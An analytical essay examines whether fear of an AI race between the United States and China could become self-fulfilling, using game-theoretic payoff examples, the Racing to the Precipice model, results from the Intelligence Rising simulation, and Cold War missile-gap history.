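American fear of a German atomic bomb never led Germany to build one, partly because German physicists had no idea how far the Americans had got. A mistaken belief about a rival can come true only if the rival notices the actions it leads to and reacts to them.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton defined such a prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes it come true. In his main example, set in 1932, a false rumour spreads that a fictional bank is unsound, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails within two days. In another, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. Whoever spread the false belief can then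 cite the outcome as proof. By the same reasoning, an AI race in 2030 would not show that people who believed one was under way in 2025 were right at the time.

States can frighten each other even if nobody starts with a false belief. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, explains that because no world government can hold states to their promises, a state can't be sure that a peaceful neighbour will stay peaceful. The security dilemma arises when the state arms to protect itself with weapons that could also be used to attack. The neighbour arms in turn and comes to see the first state as hostile. This can lead to a spiral in which each side regards its own steps as defensive and takes the other's as confirmation of its fears.

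Outsiders can rarely recognise a spiral from behaviour alone, because fear and greed lead to the same hostile acts. Jervis therefore searches the archives for evidence that leaders deeply feared the other side, thought they were only defending what they had, and would have welcomed a stable settlement. Nobody has such records for Washington and Beijing in 2026.

### When belief matters

A party's payoffs determine whether a belief about a rival changes what the party does. The table gives one party's payoffs in an invented example.

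| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability this party assigns to the rival racing. Holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Racing is better when 3 − p is greater than 4 − 4p, or when p is above one third. A party would therefore switch from holding back to racing if its estimate rose from 30% to 40%.

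If the payoff for racing against a rival that holds back is 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff for racing is 5 − 3p. That is more than the 4 − 4p expected from holding back for every value of p, so the party races whatever it believes, as in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first payoff table.

The threshold also depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If holding back against a racer has a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0, racing is better only when p is above two thirds. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's second table, the threshold is zero, so the slightest doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice, and reassurance would have to be almost perfect.

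### How two sightings can start a race

Suppose party A has the payoffs in the table and thinks there is a 20% chance that party B is racing. A then sees B stockpiling chips. A racer would do this 90% of the time, but a party that wasn't racing would also do it 50% of the time as a precaution. The sighting multiplies A's odds that B is racing by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises A's belief to 31%. A second, independent sighting raises it to 45%. That is past the threshold, so A starts to race even though B wasn't racing.

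A has made no error in its reasoning, but B will take both precautions one time in four even if it isn't racing. If A had looked for the first precaution and not found it, its belief that B is racing would have dropped to about 5%. False alarms become much more common if officials remember the alarming signs they found and forget the ones they looked for and didn't find.

B can now notice that A is hurrying. If B has the same payoffs and also starts at 20%, two sightings will take it past the threshold too, and because A is racing, B has an 81% chance of seeing both. Once B starts racing too, A's belief is true. The race is also real by the counterfactual test, because with these payoffs either party would stop if it were sure the other had stopped.

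A can make things worse by forgetting that it may have caused B's precautions. Suppose A has cut off B's supply of chips, so that even a party that wasn't racing would stockpile chips 80% of the time. Each sighting of stockpiling then multiplies the odds that B is racing by only 1.125, and two sightings raise A's estimate of that probability from 20% to 24%.

### How a small doubt can spread

A race can also begin without either side seeing signs that the other is arming. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model two governments that decide simultaneously whether to arm. Each knows its own inclination to arm but not the other's. Nearly all possible governments would most prefer that neither arm, but a few would arm whatever the other did.

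Suppose 2% of possible governments would always arm, and another 3% are nervous enough to arm when they see a 2% risk. The risk is then 5%, which is enough to make slightly calmer governments arm, and that raises the risk again. If there are enough governments at each level of nervousness, every government arms, even though each has only a 2% chance of being aggressive. The spread stops at 5% if the remaining governments would arm only at a risk of 10% or more.

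Baliga and Sjöström show that talking before governments decide whether to arm can reduce the chance of a race from certainty to almost zero, provided that aggressive governments are rare enough. This works even though nobody has to keep their word, because most governments want to avoid an unnecessary race. But in their solution the most aggressive governments send the same friendly message as the most peaceful ones, since both want the other side to stay unarmed, and only governments in between talk tough. A friendly speech from Washington or Beijing is therefore poor evidence of how aggressive that government is, even if an exchange of such speeches makes a race less likely.

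### Why knowing more can increase the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which better information about rivals can do harm. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

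A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in skill matter more than cutting corners.

The safety level of the winning team depends on what the teams know. With n teams, the formulas are as follows, with safety never going above 1:

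- If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses μ/(en).
- If each knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1).
- If every team's capability is public, the leader chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

The table gives the resulting risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What teams know | High enmity (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
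|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

If capabilities are public, the leading team takes risks whenever the second team is close, however skilled both are. At e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

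Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low, as in the right-hand column. A team that can see its lead and doesn't much mind losing has less reason to take risks. But total ignorance is always safest in this model.

Total ignorance is no longer realistic. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. In 2026, developers publish benchmark scores within hours of a launch, so their situation is much closer to the public case. Anthropic also promises in its safety policy to be more cautious if it has a significant lead, somewhat like the leader in the model.

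The model assumes that every team is already competing, so the harmful information is about how close a rival is. In the threshold example, learning that a rival isn't racing at all would instead lower p and could stop a race before it started. A government could therefore benefit from knowing what its rival is trying to do, and still be safer not knowing that the rival is only a month behind.

### What players did in Intelligence Rising

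Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. They compete to develop "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what facilitators observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

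When all research was public, a race between the companies almost always developed. Company teams stressed safety to governments but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team with a large research capacity secretly broke the agreement.

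These results are weak evidence that belief can start a race. The game puts players in race-like conditions and gives each team its own victory conditions, so players had a reason to compete before forming any beliefs about each other. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided how the players' improvised actions turned out, and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked in AI or were training to, and most groups came through word of mouth among people interested in AI risk. Most in-person games took place in Britain, so the teams playing China probably showed what such players expect of Beijing.

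A better experiment would randomly tell some groups that their rival had stopped and others that it was speeding up, then compare how much risk the groups took. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game mainly for teaching and did not set out to run such a test.

### Whether the Soviet Union reacted to the United States

The missile gap offers a test because historians know that the American belief in it was false. Kennedy took office in January 1961 and sped up production of the new Minuteman and Polaris missiles. American intelligence dropped the claim of a gap that September, but the build-up continued and eventually reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In a 1967 speech, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said the United States would not have needed so large a nuclear arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans in 1961. This is strong evidence that a mistaken belief made the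 United States build more.

It is much harder to show that the Soviet Union then built more because of the United States. The Soviets had only a handful of ICBMs in 1961. By 1970 they had over 1,250, according to Soviet documents used in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008). This growth could have been a reaction to the American build-up, but it could also have followed from the Soviet leaders' decision in 1958 to wait for a better missile. In that case, the large Soviet force the Americans had predicted would have come anyway, a few years later than they expected.

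McNamara and others came to describe the competition as a cycle of action and reaction, in which American restraint could lead to Soviet restraint. *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, disputes that view. It draws on interviews with former officials, many of whom quoted Defense Secretary Harold Brown's 1979 remark to Congress that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". The study found no evidence that American restraint had ever led to Soviet restraint. It also quotes a 1969 estimate that the Soviets were spending $16–18 billion a year on strategic forces, about twice as much as the United States, while American spending was falling.

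Brown's remark is evidence that cuts by one side do not automatically produce cuts by the other. It is weaker evidence that the Soviets ignored the United States. In Richardson's equations, a country reacts to the amount of arms its rival has, not to the latest change in that amount. A country that is behind may therefore keep building to catch up while the leader cuts. Trachtenberg and colleagues also say that American inaction often prompted adversaries to act. If so, the Soviets were reacting to the United States, but in the opposite direction from what supporters of restraint expected.

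The study doesn't deny that the two sides influenced each other. It cites a 1995 report for the Pentagon, which concluded that the Soviets responded to advances in American technology, but that the number of weapons they built depended mainly on the needs of their arms industry. A Pentagon history from 1981 found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected any sweeping generalisation about action and reaction.

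Podvig finds a similar asymmetry in the 1970s. In an internal dispute that participants called the "small civil war", Soviet military, industry and political leaders argued over whether to keep vulnerable missiles that were useful only for a first strike or build ones that could survive an attack. They chose the second option, which set the outline of the new Soviet missile programme. The United States saw a threat to its own missiles, partly because it overestimated Soviet accuracy. American intelligence thought the improved Soviet missiles would land within 220–280 metres of a target half the time, while Soviet planners put the distance at 350–400 metres. The United States then began a massive military build-up, largely in reaction to the Soviet programme.

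That American fear also came true later, but the dates suggest that the American build-up didn't cause it. The Soviet Union began deploying missiles accurate to 220 metres in 1988, and by 1991 it barely had the ability to destroy American missile silos that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. It decided to develop those missiles in 1983, when the American build-up was well under way, but Podvig's dates for the largest Soviet missile, the R-36M, suggest a routine schedule. Development of its successive versions began in 1969, 1976 and 1983, exactly seven years apart. A programme driven by American decisions would probably have been less regular.

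The Soviet designers might still have chosen a different missile in 1983 if the Americans had held back. Opening the archives hasn't removed this sort of doubt. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to press the West over Berlin. That looks aggressive, but Jervis points out that Khrushchev's aims in Berlin were largely defensive and included keeping nuclear weapons out of West German hands.

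The Cold War therefore provides good evidence for half of the idea that belief in a race can start one. Mistaken American beliefs led to more American weapons. Historians still disagree about how much those weapons sped up the Soviet buildup, even after sixty years and with many of the records open.

### Whether American talk is speeding up China

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race spreads, even if it isn't racing now. To show this had happened, we would need a change in China's plans that followed a particular American statement or rule and went beyond earlier plans. The change would also have to bring China to advanced AI sooner. Building a Chinese chip industry to replace American suppliers doesn't necessarily do that.

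The best evidence would be internal Chinese documents that gave the American move as the reason. Without them, it would help to compare China's support for AI with its support for a priority that Washington has said less about, such as new medicines. If both rose together, general industrial policy would be the likelier explanation.

| Change in China | Fits a reaction to the United States | Fits earlier plans or other causes |
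|---|---|---|
| "East Data, West Computing" project, early 2022 | – | It began months before the sweeping American chip controls of October 2022 |
| Huawei's AI buildings at Horinger, from June 2025 | The controls had cut off the best American chips | China's ambitions in high technology go back decades |
| Approval needed to buy H200 chips, by spring 2026 | Beijing may have feared another cut-off | The rule protects Huawei's sales |
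| AGI clause in the Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | It followed the American AI plan of July 2025 | The same Chinese phrase has appeared in AI plans since 2017 |
| Draft export controls on AI, October 2026 | They resemble American export controls | China already restricted exports of some AI algorithms in 2020 |

China's clearest reaction is its drive to replace American chips. None of these changes shows China moving faster towards AGI because of what Americans have said. The table can't separate the effects of American talk and export controls, because China has faced both since 2022.

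Chinese leaders have had far more than two reasons to think the United States is racing. If they had the payoffs in the first example, they should have started racing by now. They may not expect AGI soon, or they may think coming second would do them little harm, which would put their threshold much higher. A shortage of chips is a less likely explanation, given their reluctance to buy H200s. American talk does not seem to have led China to race so far, but it could have more effect if Chinese officials came to expect superintelligence within a few years.

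An American move that did not affect China's chip supply would provide a cleaner test. If Congress funded a government AGI project, and within a year Beijing moved its best chips into a few large sites and told its leading developers to stop publishing their models, that would be good evidence of a reaction, especially if nothing in the Five-Year Plan had suggested these steps.

### What could interrupt the process

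Merton thought that people could break the circle only by abandoning the belief that started it, and he doubted that education would be enough to make them do so. The missile gap shows that abandoning the belief may come too late, so verified information is most useful before a government has committed itself. Satellite photographs corrected the American estimate in 1961, but by then the new missiles had budgets, factories and supporters in Congress.

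It also helps if a state that cheats would need a long time to gain a meaningful advantage. In *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011), two states add weapons one unit at a time, and each can attack once it has a certain multiple of the other's arms. They stop building when neither could reach that multiple by adding one more unit before the other responded. If a successful attack takes twice the defender's arms, they stop at two units each, because three against two isn't enough. If either could add two units unseen, they would each build three. Worse monitoring therefore leads to more weapons, even between states that know each other's aims.

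For AI, the equivalent question is how long a country could keep a very large training run secret. Inspectors would shorten that time if they could count chips and check what the chips were being used for. But algorithms keep improving, and Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be much harder to monitor.

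Reciprocal limits can also change the payoffs. If racing alone is worth 5 points, reassurance is useless. A deal that took an average of 2 points from a lone racer, through sanctions or lost access to chips, would lower that payoff to 3 and restore the example in which belief matters. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the penalty for those caught would have to be 4 points.

Past attempts to negotiate limits have had mixed results. Baliga and Sjöström recall that Winston Churchill proposed a pause in building warships for 1913, and that Germany took a hard line. In 1935 Britain and Germany agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one, but Hitler never meant to respect the deal. The United States and the Soviet Union had more success with their 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. It covered tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could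 probably detect from outside, but left out underground tests, which were harder to check.

Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if broader agreements fail, because it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. Neither side would have to publish how capable its best models are. Inspectors could also confirm that each side's training runs were below an agreed size without telling either how close the other was.
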